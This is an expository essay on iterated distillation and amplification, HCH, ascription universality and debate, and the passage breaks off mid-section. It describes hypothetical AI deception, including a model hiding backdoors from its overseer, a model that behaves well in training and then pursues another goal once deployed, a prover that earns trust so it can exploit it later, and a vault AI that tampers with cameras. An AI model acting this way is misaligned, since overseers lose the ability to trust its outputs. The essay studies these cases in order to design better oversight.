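# Can all cognitive work be decomposed? The decomposability and universality assumptions behind iterated distillation and amplification

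## How iterated distillation and amplification works, and what it assumes

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person can judge unaided. Paul Christiano developed the idea in essays from 2016 onwards, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a concrete training method. It alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to several copies of the current model and combining their answers. In distillation, the trainers teach a single, faster model to give the same answers directly. That model replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats.

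Iterated distillation and amplification depends on the general claim that one can answer a hard question by combining answers to easier questions, each small enough for a worker with little time. Researchers call this decomposability, or the factored cognition hypothesis. A further claim, universality, is that a system built this way has no upper limit on what it can understand, so with enough work it can understand whatever any reasoning process of comparable size understands. Neither claim is obvious, and both have weaker and stronger versions that are easy to confuse.

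### Tasks without a training signal

Training a machine-learning system requires someone or something to score its output. A short program can work out who won a game of Go. A person can show a system how to label photographs or drive, or judge its attempts. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks where neither option works, such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or advancing a science. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the material to tell whether someone else has done them well.

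Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. Trainers could have a model imitate the judgements of human planners, but those judgements may be far from the best available. They could train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each data point would take ten years to collect. In practice people tend to train on something measurable that correlates with what they want, such as reported user satisfaction. This runs into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system under strong pressure to raise satisfaction scores may find it easier to manipulate the people who give the scores than to serve them.

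### One round of the loop

Call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify(X) for H working together with several copies of X. The question Q is which of the two transit designs is better. A round then runs like this:

1. H asks a subquestion that would help, for instance how the total costs of the two designs compare.
2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion (how useful each design would be to riders, what might go wrong with it), up to a fixed number.
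4. H weighs the subanswers and writes an answer A to the original question.
5. The trainers add the pair (Q, A) to a dataset and train X to produce A when it sees Q alone.

Any subquestion can be the main question of another round. For example, estimating a project's total cost breaks into estimating the costs of construction, maintenance and the disruption caused by building. Estimating the construction cost then breaks into finding comparable projects and working out how the project differs from them. The designers therefore have to assemble a set of training questions that covers all these smaller questions as well as the ones people want answered for their own sake.

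At the start, X answers at random and is no help to H, so H can answer only the questions H could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle simple questions, H uses copies of X to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. X is repeatedly trained to match Amplify(X), which improves whenever X does. In OpenAI's plain-language account, the hoped-for result is a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks, even though training began with no direct signal for them.

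To reduce the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and used it to generate the training data. Their experiments replaced H with a hand-written program and used small algorithmic puzzles, so they say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

X learns only from the pairs of questions and answers, not from the tree of subquestions, which the trainers discard. It may therefore reach the same answers by a different route, using heuristics that apply to the problem as a whole. This means a decomposition can be too slow for practical use and still be good enough to produce training data, which answers the objection that no competent planner would work in such a roundabout way. A more serious objection remains, that some questions may have no decomposition, however inefficient,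 that leads to the right answer.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search through possible moves improved on a neural network's initial suggestions, and the network was then trained to predict the search's results. But the rules of Go define success, while IDA has no such outside standard. The standard for a good transit design comes only from how H combines the answers, which involves judgements such as how much a faster commute for one district is worth or which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill.

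### HCH, the limit of the loop

If distillation were perfect, each new X would reproduce Amplify(X) exactly. After one round, X would answer as H does alone. After two, it would answer as H does with assistants who are each as good as H, and after three, those assistants would have assistants of their own. Repeating this without end would produce HCH, Christiano's recursive abbreviation for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an idealised, unlimited tree of people, each with little time, who delegate subquestions to further copies of the tree.

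If each person in such a tree asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels contains about 10^30 people, far more than have ever lived. Perfect distillation would match it after only 100 rounds, since each round adds a level. In this sense, the trained model, if all goes well, approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, the one system that amplification leaves unchanged: Amplify(HCH) = HCH. Reaching it through training would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, so nobody will ever build it. HCH is useful as a test case because if even this unlimited tree could not do a task, there is little reason to expect a loop designed to approximate the tree to do it. For finite trees, the key quantity is the budget, the total number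 of calls or steps that the workers may use.

### Three strengths of the assumption

The weakest version, *local help*, is that H with several copies of X does better than one copy of X alone, by any margin. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption of their method and present it as undemanding. If ten copies working together are only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their combined answers. Coordinating copies should also be easier than coordinating people. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not split into parallel parts, and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields despite these difficulties, which Christiano and colleagues count as support for the assumption.

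A stronger version, the *limit claim*, is that for every question of interest, there is some finite budget with which HCH answers it well.

*Universality* is a still stronger assumption. It says that for any computation of a given size, HCH with a modestly larger budget knows whatever that computation knows. This caps the budget and compares HCH with other computations instead of testing it on a list of interesting questions. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) compared this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. He also proposed a definition, ascription universality, as a first step towards specifying what "knows whatever" means, and called it preliminary and still somewhat informal.

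Universality implies the limit claim, at least for questions that some computation can answer well. But the limit claim can hold without universality. For example, a tree that needs 10^30 workers to match a thousand-step program is compatible with the limit claim but falls far short of universality.

Local help does not imply the limit claim, as a comparison of two loops shows. Both start at 1 on the same performance scale. One gains 10% in every round, while the other gains 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each round.

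| Rounds | Steady 10% gain | Gain halves each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

Local help holds in every round of both columns, but one loop multiplies performance by about 117 in 50 rounds, while the other levels off at a total gain of about 21%. The product (1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)(1 + g₃)… stays bounded exactly when the gains g₁, g₂, g₃… have a finite sum. Unbounded growth can still be slow. If the gain in round n is 10% divided by n, performance grows without limit but only about doubles in the first thousand rounds.

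An improvement "by any margin" may also be too small to offset what distillation loses, because X tends to be somewhat worse than the amplified system it imitates. If amplification adds 10% and distillation then takes away 10%, the net factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and X gets slightly worse each round. For X to keep improving, the gain has to exceed the loss in late rounds as well as early ones.

There can also be a ceiling on particular questions while performance on everything else keeps rising. Suppose that H's brain stores a random yes-or-no value for every possible string of bits, and that the only way to look one up is to read the string to H at one bit per second. If each copy of H works for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, then no tree of copies can look up the value of a 901-bit string, whatever its budget. No single copy hears the whole string, and because the values are random, the values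 of shorter strings give no clue. This doesn't matter if the values are arbitrary bits, but if they stand for know-how that an expert uses to make good predictions, and that takes longer than one session to recall, a model that has absorbed the know-how in some other way will outperform the tree.

### Usefulness, oversight and intent

IDA is useful only if local help and the limit claim both hold. Local help gives each round something to teach, and the limit claim makes the result the rounds approach worth reaching. Hubinger ties IDA's usefulness to whether HCH is "sufficiently universal" to solve the hard problems people want advanced AI for, which is the limit claim. He makes the claim easier to satisfy by allowing the person at each node to be the sort of person, training included, who would actually supply the data, rather than an arbitrary member of the public. "Some finite budget" is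 too generous for practical purposes, though. A tree of 10^30 people is within reach because it is only 100 levels deep, but no one could run enough rounds for a tree a billion levels deep, even though it is also finite.

Safe oversight of a capable model requires more, because Amplify(X) also acts as the judge. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important applications the amplified system would supply a reward for the model to maximise, instead of answers to copy. Suppose a model in training proposes a transit design that it can predict will impress any evaluator and then fail in its eighth year. An overseer could answer questions about transit well by any ordinary standard, miss this one fact, and reward the proposal. Safe oversight therefore depends on how the overseer's knowledge compares with the model's, which the limit claim does not address. This is why *Towards formalizing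 universality* makes the alignment of IDA depend largely on whether HCH is ascription universal. The cap on the budget also matters, since trainers could hardly run an overseer that needs a million times the model's computation to keep up with it.

IDA also requires distillation to preserve the model's good intent, which could fail even if every question decomposed perfectly. In Hubinger's terms, outer alignment means that the training objective is one people would want a model to pursue. For imitative IDA, this depends on whether HCH itself behaves well. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that actually pursues that objective. A model might match Amplify(X) on every training question while pursuing a different goal, then act on that goal once deployed. As a safeguard, Hubinger suggests having the amplified system periodically inspect the model with tools for reading its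 internal workings. He thinks this inspection is necessary, but that a deceptive model could make it very hard.

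## Universality defined, and the reasoning that is hardest to match

Testing whether HCH is universal requires a definition of what it means for a computation to know something and a way to compare what two systems know. *Towards formalizing universality* proposes both. In Christiano's notation, A is the overseeing system, such as HCH, and C is the computation whose knowledge A has to match, which could be a trained model or the entire process that trained it.

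### Reading beliefs off a system

The way to find out what A believes is to ask it. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and A answers "probably", that counts as A's belief. This method would fail for a system that lies, or for one that understands only Spanish when the questions are in English. That is acceptable because an overseer is only useful if people can ask it questions and rely on the answers.

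C may never answer a question in words, so Christiano allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to it:

- Feed it questions in some encoding and take its outputs at face value.
- Treat it as pursuing a goal, and work out what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. From a chess program's moves, one might infer that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one move's worth of time).
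- Ask how its output would have differed if the facts had been different. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, then in some sense it knows that 113,327 is prime.

The last method is hard to make precise, because 113,327 is prime and could not have been otherwise. Christiano requires A to match the beliefs that *any* reasonable method ascribes to C, so he doesn't choose among the methods. He has no exact definition of "reasonable" and calls this the most informal step in the definition. His guiding idea is that the method must not do the hard work itself. For instance, it would be cheating to credit a program that prints "yes" to every question with knowing every true theorem.

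### When one set of beliefs dominates another

The obvious way to compare A with C is to require A's estimate of every quantity to be closer to the truth. No system could pass this test. Someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly revise some of their other estimates in the wrong direction, and a poorly informed guesser is sometimes right. Christiano therefore brings in an observer, who compares the two sets of beliefs without knowing the truth. A's beliefs epistemically dominate C's, from this observer's point of view, if

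𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is any bounded quantity. It can be a yes-or-no fact, coded as 1 or 0.
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the beliefs of A and C. Each is like an infinite table that lists an estimate for every quantity.
- Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, for example that A's estimate of X is near 0.2 and C's is near 0.7.
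- 𝔼 is the observer's own expectation, and the vertical bar means "given".

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects A's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, the observer defers to A's estimate, whatever else they learn about A or C.

Christiano requires Φ to be "nice", meaning roughly that it is simple to define and specifies table entries only approximately, finitely many at a time. This guards against paradoxes in which X is about the estimates themselves. For example, if X is 1 when A's estimate of X is below one half and 0 otherwise, no estimate can be right. He describes this as the weakest restriction that might avoid the problem, and he isn't sure that the whole condition is exactly right.

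A small example shows how demanding the condition is. X is 1 if a computer design contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control, and the observer initially thinks this has a 50% chance of being true. A has a test that is right 80% of the time, and C has a different test that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The example compares a version of A that sees only its own test with a version that sees both.

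| A's test | C's test | C's estimate | A's estimate, own test only | A's estimate, both tests | Observer's estimate, told A's and C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| backdoor | backdoor | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| backdoor | clean | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| clean | backdoor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| clean | clean | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With only its own test, A is more accurate than C and well calibrated, so when it puts the risk at 20%, there is a backdoor 20% of the time. It still doesn't dominate C, because C's estimate adds information. In the third row, an observer who hears 0.20 from A and 0.70 from C should settle on 0.37. Once A sees both tests, the observer can ignore C in every row. A can still be further from the truth than C on a particular design. For example, if the design in the third row does have a backdoor, C's 0.70 was the better guess.

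Dominance also depends on how a system reaches its beliefs. Suppose two programs produce identical estimates, one through a long calculation and the other because someone typed in a lucky guess. An observer who knows how both work may trust only the first.

### An overseer for each computation

No fixed overseer A can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers A[C], one for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, from the observer's point of view, A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, A[C] may also use C itself as a hint, such as by inspecting a neural network's weights and activations during training.

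In the comments under *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gives two targets for how much bigger A[C] has to be. The first is that max-HCH, a version of HCH that assumes perfect optimisation, should with a budget of kN dominate max-HCH with a budget of N, for some constant k above 1. The second is that HCH with advice and a budget of kN should dominate ordinary HCH with a budget of N. In HCH with advice, a perfect search first finds the short text that HCH rates as most informative for the question.

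It matters that k stays constant as N grows. If k is 3, overseeing a computation of a million steps takes three million steps, and overseeing that overseer takes nine million. If overseeing N steps took N^2 steps instead, the first overseer would need 10^12 steps and the second 10^24.

### The hidden backdoor

Christiano explains the link to safety with the example of an AI that proposes a computer design containing a backdoor. If C knows that the backdoor will work, and A[C] dominates C, then A[C] knows it too and can rate the design lower. The same applies if C tries to exploit a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking one kind of consequence, because A[C] would also know about that flaw.

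The table above shows what goes wrong without dominance. Suppose C wants its backdoors to get through. It can choose to submit only designs that A's test passes and its own test flags, as in the third row. An overseer with only A's test puts the risk at 20% each time, but the real rate is 37% because C has selected the designs. An overseer with both tests puts the risk at 37% and can refuse them. Christiano describes dominance as stronger than a fixed limit on how often A fails, because even if C is plotting something, its plotting gives the observer no extra reason to expect harm.

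The guarantee covers what the observer expects, so C can still get lucky by acting on an assumption that A considers silly but is in fact true. This luck becomes a serious problem if someone searches through a huge number of computations and keeps one that fools A. Christiano responds by treating the whole search as C, so A must dominate the selection process as well as the computation it selects.

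### Four kinds of reasoning to catch up with

An appendix to *Towards formalizing universality* discusses which computations would be hard to dominate. Christiano calls this discussion "extremely informal". In the first three cases, the computation C searches through many programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers past questions, and then uses f on new ones. The cases differ in how f works.

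In the case of deduction, f reasons to an answer from a set of axioms, which might include the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can match f if it can see the past questions. It follows f's deductions and finds that the axioms make the known answers probable. By Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence well, the axioms are then likely to be true. HCH can follow the same deductions on a new question and reach the same conclusions as f.

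**Modelling.** In the next case, f simulates a physical situation and reads its answer off the result. HCH can establish that the simulation is accurate in the same way as before, but is left with a large amount of low-level data. Christiano's extreme example is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing Alice and Bob. A reasonable method might ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this computation, yet nothing in it is labelled "Alice". HCH has to search for what he calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that links arrangements of atoms to facts about people. A rule gains support if it explains further facts that HCH already knows. He hopes that this search is not much harder than the search that found f, because physics that predicts everyday facts must already encode part of the link.

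The third f uses alien reasoning, a method unlike anything a person would do, to estimate the chance that the stock market will rise today. It sets up a square grid of numbers, with a row and a column for each of many yes-or-no statements, the first being that the market will rise. The number in row i and column j stands for the probability that statements i and j are both true. Known facts restrict the grid. If i and j together imply k, then "i and j" cannot be more probable than "i and k". The grid must also be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the statements may have a negative expected square. Of all the grids that fit, f picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole grid, and outputs its first entry.

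If f forecasts well, the other entries presumably carry information about the world too, and A has to match them. There is a mathematical argument for why such grids tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't want HCH to depend on it. Finding the argument could be much harder than finding f, and a version people can follow could be far longer than f. For other methods that work, there may be no such argument.

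HCH therefore has to learn from f's success. It can fairly easily conclude that f's forecasts are good, but working out what the rest of the grid means and whether to believe it is much harder. Christiano suggests that HCH compare two explanations. One is that choosing the largest determinant happens to give good forecasts. The other is that real situations tend to correspond to grids with large determinants, once each row is matched to the right statement. The second explains both why the restrictions match known facts and why the forecasts succeed. If it is also simpler than two separate assumptions, a careful Bayesian will prefer it and come to trust the other entries. Christiano concedes that he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning for this setting.

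The last case is deliberation and self-improvement, where C contains a process f that designs a new method of reasoning, g. f starts using g with little or no testing, so there is no record of success to learn from. But f had reasons to expect g to work, and an overseer that dominates f knows those reasons. The overseer must then keep up with g, which is the original problem again, except that the overseer is now slightly better informed.

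Christiano is tentatively optimistic about self-improvement and much more worried about opaque methods that simply work. When there are reasons behind what f does, A can find and check them. With an opaque method, evidence that it works is also evidence that its internal states track something real, so A can't dismiss those states. But this evidence doesn't help A interpret them. In both the modelling and the alien case, HCH can match f only if searching for the right interpretation is computationally feasible, which is so far only a hope.

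### Dependence on the observer

The definition requires A to know everything the observer knows. One commenter asked what happens if X is a random number the observer has just thought of. A can't know it, so A dominates nothing from that observer's point of view. The commenter suggested the weaker condition that further information about A and C should not change the observer's mind once they have heard A's estimate of X.

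Christiano replied that this has the same problem, because A still has to know what the observer knows. Suppose A and C both know that the first box holds £0 and the second holds £10, but only the observer knows that X is the amount in the second box. A doesn't know which box X refers to, so it estimates £5. If the observer then learns that C believes the second box holds £10, they will immediately abandon A's estimate.

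Christiano finds this tolerable when a company's engineers are judging their own product. Based on their own beliefs, they can conclude that the system serves its users well, though users with different beliefs may disagree. It is a bigger problem for HCH. He expects that arbitrary, complicated inputs will sometimes make people behave badly, so a safe HCH would restrict what each person sees. But people reveal some of their knowledge only in response to long inputs, as with the 901-bit strings that nobody can hear in a 15-minute session. A restricted HCH lacks that knowledge, so it can't be universal from the point of view of someone who has it.

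One could judge universality from the viewpoint of a less informed observer. Christiano compares this to learning that you would trust an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks this should be fairly reassuring, although the AI might cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted. He regards this dependence on an observer as a side effect of how he defines universality. A better definition would probably need an account of justified belief, and he notes that philosophers have worked on similar problems but haven't made enough progress for this purpose.

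### Which beliefs count

Another commenter argued that behaviour alone never determines what a system believes, because an observer who allows for irrationality can fit many beliefs to the same outputs. Christiano's definition doesn't need a single right answer, since A has to compete with every reasonable ascription. Silly ascriptions don't make this harder. If someone claims that an addition program has views on which sums please God, those views carry no information, so A loses nothing by ignoring them. C becomes hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

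In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger identifies a more troublesome gap. If every answer that a deceptive system would ever give its programmers were recorded in a giant lookup table, the table would give the same deceptive answers without doing any reasoning. Anyone who looked for hidden beliefs only in its internal workings would find none and might declare it safe. Nobody will build a table that large, but distillation could similarly produce a model that has absorbed the outputs of harmful reasoning without doing the reasoning itself. Hubinger's remedy is to count the beliefs of whatever process produced the system. This is easy to add to a definition but hard to carry out, because overseers would have to understand the whole training process as well as the finished model.

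Hubinger used a slightly different definition, under which a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. Christiano responded that this was probably the better approach in the long run. A question on the Alignment Forum, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, brought out an odd consequence of Hubinger's definition. A streetlight with a light sensor "states" that it is dark by switching on, and there is nothing more to learn from it, so it passes his test. But nobody would use it to oversee an AI. IDA needs an overseer that states everything it knows and also knows as much as the system it oversees.

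### Ramanujan's intuition

Alex Zhu asked *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and often could not explain how he reached them. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. If HCH is ascription universal, it should epistemically dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can *check* such results, but saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

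One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved every version of the puzzle, and said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

In hindsight, the solution breaks into short steps. If the house is number x, the two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a Pell equation whose solutions come from the continued fraction for √2. One solution is 577² − 2 × 408² = 1, which gives n = 288 and x = 204. A number theorist would recognise the equation quickly, so the example is less mysterious than the anecdote makes it seem. Still, a worker who can verify each step may not know how to find the first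 one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a related doubt in his exchange with Christiano about short-lived workers.

Zhu's doubt applies in full if HCH can't consult the prover, because HCH then has to find an equally good method within its budget, without hints or advice. If HCH can consult the prover, it can check the prover's record on theorems that already have proofs. It can then believe the prover's new claims because the past ones were true, without sharing the prover's intuition. This is the easy part of Christiano's alien-reasoning case, where a Bayesian learns that f's outputs are reliable.

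The remaining difficulty is that the prover's intuition may also contain information that a record of proved theorems does not test. A prover that gives true answers to win people's trust, and plans to exploit that trust later, has the same record as an honest one. To dominate it, HCH would have to know about the plan.

### What it costs to understand a computation

Even if HCH can always recover the knowledge embedded in a computation, it might need more than kN steps to do so. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested that the number of steps could grow faster than linearly in N, perhaps faster than any polynomial. Discovering why a program works can be much harder than writing it. To understand the Ramanujan-like prover, for example, HCH might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and then have to recognise the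 prover's search as an approximation to that theory.

Another commenter proposed a weaker fallback, in which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand within kN steps. This would keep people safe from what they don't understand, but it would also reject useful systems that are merely hard to follow, and developers who skipped the check would have better systems. The commenter doubted that Christiano was arguing for this version.

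By the end of 2021, Christiano was making a similar argument himself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering, even though people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

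The researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One would translate what the model knows into human terms, while the other would work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that, so it would fail exactly when people are fooled.

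Christiano and colleagues consider using amplification to tell the two reporters apart, and find a counterexample that they call "gradient descent is more efficient than science". The approach seems promising because people with AI assistants could understand far more cases and label them correctly, so the second reporter would start to score worse. But the counterexample applies even if amplification works as well as anyone could hope, with assistants that do science capably and report it honestly.

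Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Assisted humans learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. For example, the report compares training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, with training a system that can also explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more effort. The vault's AI might then exploit some physical fact about transistors that even the assisted humans had not discovered, so they would label the tampered video as safe.

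In the terms used for HCH, the counterexample means that k may be very large or may grow with N. The tree might still be able to understand the model, but doing so could take much more computation than training it. The goal is an overseer that adds only a small amount of computation, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason to go without one.

The paper rejects a method once it can describe one plausible situation in which the method fails, without claiming that the situation is likely. It also says that the counterexample would be defeated by a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. The counterexample therefore removes the reason for assuming that k is small, but it doesn't measure k in any real case.

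Having the trained model should help. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe. Discovering the code might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but recognising which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects might take only a few. This is the bridging hypothesis from 2019, and it has the same difficulty. If the best predictive model contains nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond", people need some way to tell a correct match from one that merely looks right to them.

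The report also requires less than ascription universality, only truthful answers to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It leaves borderline cases aside. An overseer that met this standard might catch the hidden backdoor without knowing everything the computer's designer knows.

Even this has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The idea is that a truthful reporter will answer differently when two different situations look identical on camera, while one that imitates a human viewer will not. But a bad reporter could also vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers, picking any story that fits the video, and answering as if that story were true.

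Experiments on models suggest the same, though they test simpler methods than amplification. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. Some techniques use no human labels, and others train on easy cases in the hope that the model generalises to hard ones. Combining methods sometimes helped, but none did reliably well on all three challenges.

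Nobody appears to have proved that any realistic scheme is ascription universal. A proof would need a formal account of which belief ascriptions are reasonable, and neither Christiano's definition nor the later discussion supplies one. Christiano divided the remaining question into whether a scheme would be universal under perfect optimisation and whether real tools, such as interpretability or sharing weights with C, can substitute for it. He thought that none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. He preferred to start with the idealised question, where complexity theory offers exact results about which problems a debate or a tree of limited reasoners can solve.

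## What complexity theory says about trees of limited reasoners

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. To apply it to HCH, researchers replace the person with a simple mathematical stand-in and ask which problems a tree of these stand-ins can solve. A large enough tree can solve problems far beyond any of its members, which seems to strongly support decomposability. But the proofs start from problems that someone already knows how to solve step by step, while IDA is meant for problems that nobody knows how to solve that way.

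### The person as a polynomial-time procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. H never makes mistakes, and the AI models that H works with may have unlimited computing power. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

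- **P** contains the problems that H can solve alone, such as whether a number is prime.
- **NP** contains the problems where H can check a proof of a "yes" answer, such as whether some timetable satisfies a list of constraints.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is which player can force a win in a game with a limited number of turns.
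- **EXP** contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ.

Each class includes the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, and most expect every step in the list to add new problems, though nobody has proved this for any single step. Exponential growth is much faster than polynomial growth. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10^30.

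### Fifteen workers and one formula

The standard example of a PSPACE problem is a quantified Boolean formula, a statement about variables that are each either true or false. Here is one with three variables:

∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (y ≠ z)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is a value of" and ∀ means "for every value of". The formula means that there is a value of x such that, whatever y is, some value of z makes the bracket true.

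The worker at the top of the tree gives the formula to two assistants, one with x set to true and the other with x set to false. The formula only has to hold for *some* x, so the top worker reports "true" if either assistant does. Each assistant tries both values of y in the same way, but reports "true" only if both answers are "true", because the formula has to hold for every y. The next four workers each try both values of z and report "true" if either answer is "true". The last eight have no variables left to set, so they evaluate the bracket. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 workers.

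| x | y | Bracket if z is true | Bracket if z is false | The worker trying z reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false |

Both rows with x true end in "true", so the first assistant reports "true". One of the rows with x false ends in "false", so the other assistant reports "false". The top worker needs only one "true" and concludes that the formula is true.

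Each worker sees at most the formula, a few values and two one-word answers. An extra variable adds one level to the tree and one value to each message, but it doubles the bottom row. With 30 variables, the tree has only 31 levels but about 2.1 billion workers. Depth looks easy to add in IDA because each round of perfect distillation adds a whole level. A standard method rewrites any PSPACE problem as a formula of this kind in polynomial time, so trees of polynomial depth can solve the entire class.

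### Debate follows one path through the tree

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. For the formula above, Alice chooses the ∃ variables and Bob chooses the ∀ variable. The judge sees only the three final values and evaluates the bracket once. Alice can always win by setting x to true and then making z the opposite of Bob's y. If she sets x to false, Bob can win by setting y to false. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a strategy that always wins, so three moves and one judgement replace 15 workers.

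Irving and colleagues proved that debate with polynomially many moves and perfect play can solve any PSPACE problem. With only one move, where a single AI offers a proof and H checks it, the limit is NP. They also give an example that decomposes more naturally, counting the primes up to a large number. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number for primality.

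Irving and colleagues match debate to games of polynomial length and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, which are equivalent descriptions of PSPACE. In amplification, however, a person has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate an opponent finds the weak point, so debate could work even where no person would know what to ask. Debate can also be shallower. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, one debater names a destination, the other names a better one if possible, and the judge compares the two, while a tree of workers who each compare two destinations needs about ten levels.

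More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to read very few bits. In its method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks Alice's result for that step against the step's two inputs. For a circuit with a million logic gates, this takes about 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate and three for the values. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that debate can decide efficiently. However, it assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that everyone knows the circuit in advance, so nobody has to work out what the steps should be.

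### Notes, subquestions and pointers

The power of a tree also depends on what its workers can pass to each other. The research organisation Ought studied how to divide thinking into short tasks. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, it compared several schemes built from workers who have 15 minutes each.

The simplest is iteration, in which each worker reads the last one's notes, adds to them and passes them on. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) in effect proves that such a chain is enough for PSPACE. The proof uses a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each worker carries out one step of the machine and sends the next worker a full copy of the tape. This works as long as the tape fits in one message.

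*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) finds the matching limit for language models. A model that keeps summarising its own progress can solve any problem if the working memory required fits in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. No other way of managing a single context can do better.

Recursion lets workers ask subquestions. To multiply 351 by 5,019, a worker can ask others for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019, then add the answers. Ought gives each question a budget of calls, which the worker divides among the subquestions. Any unused calls return to the worker who asked.

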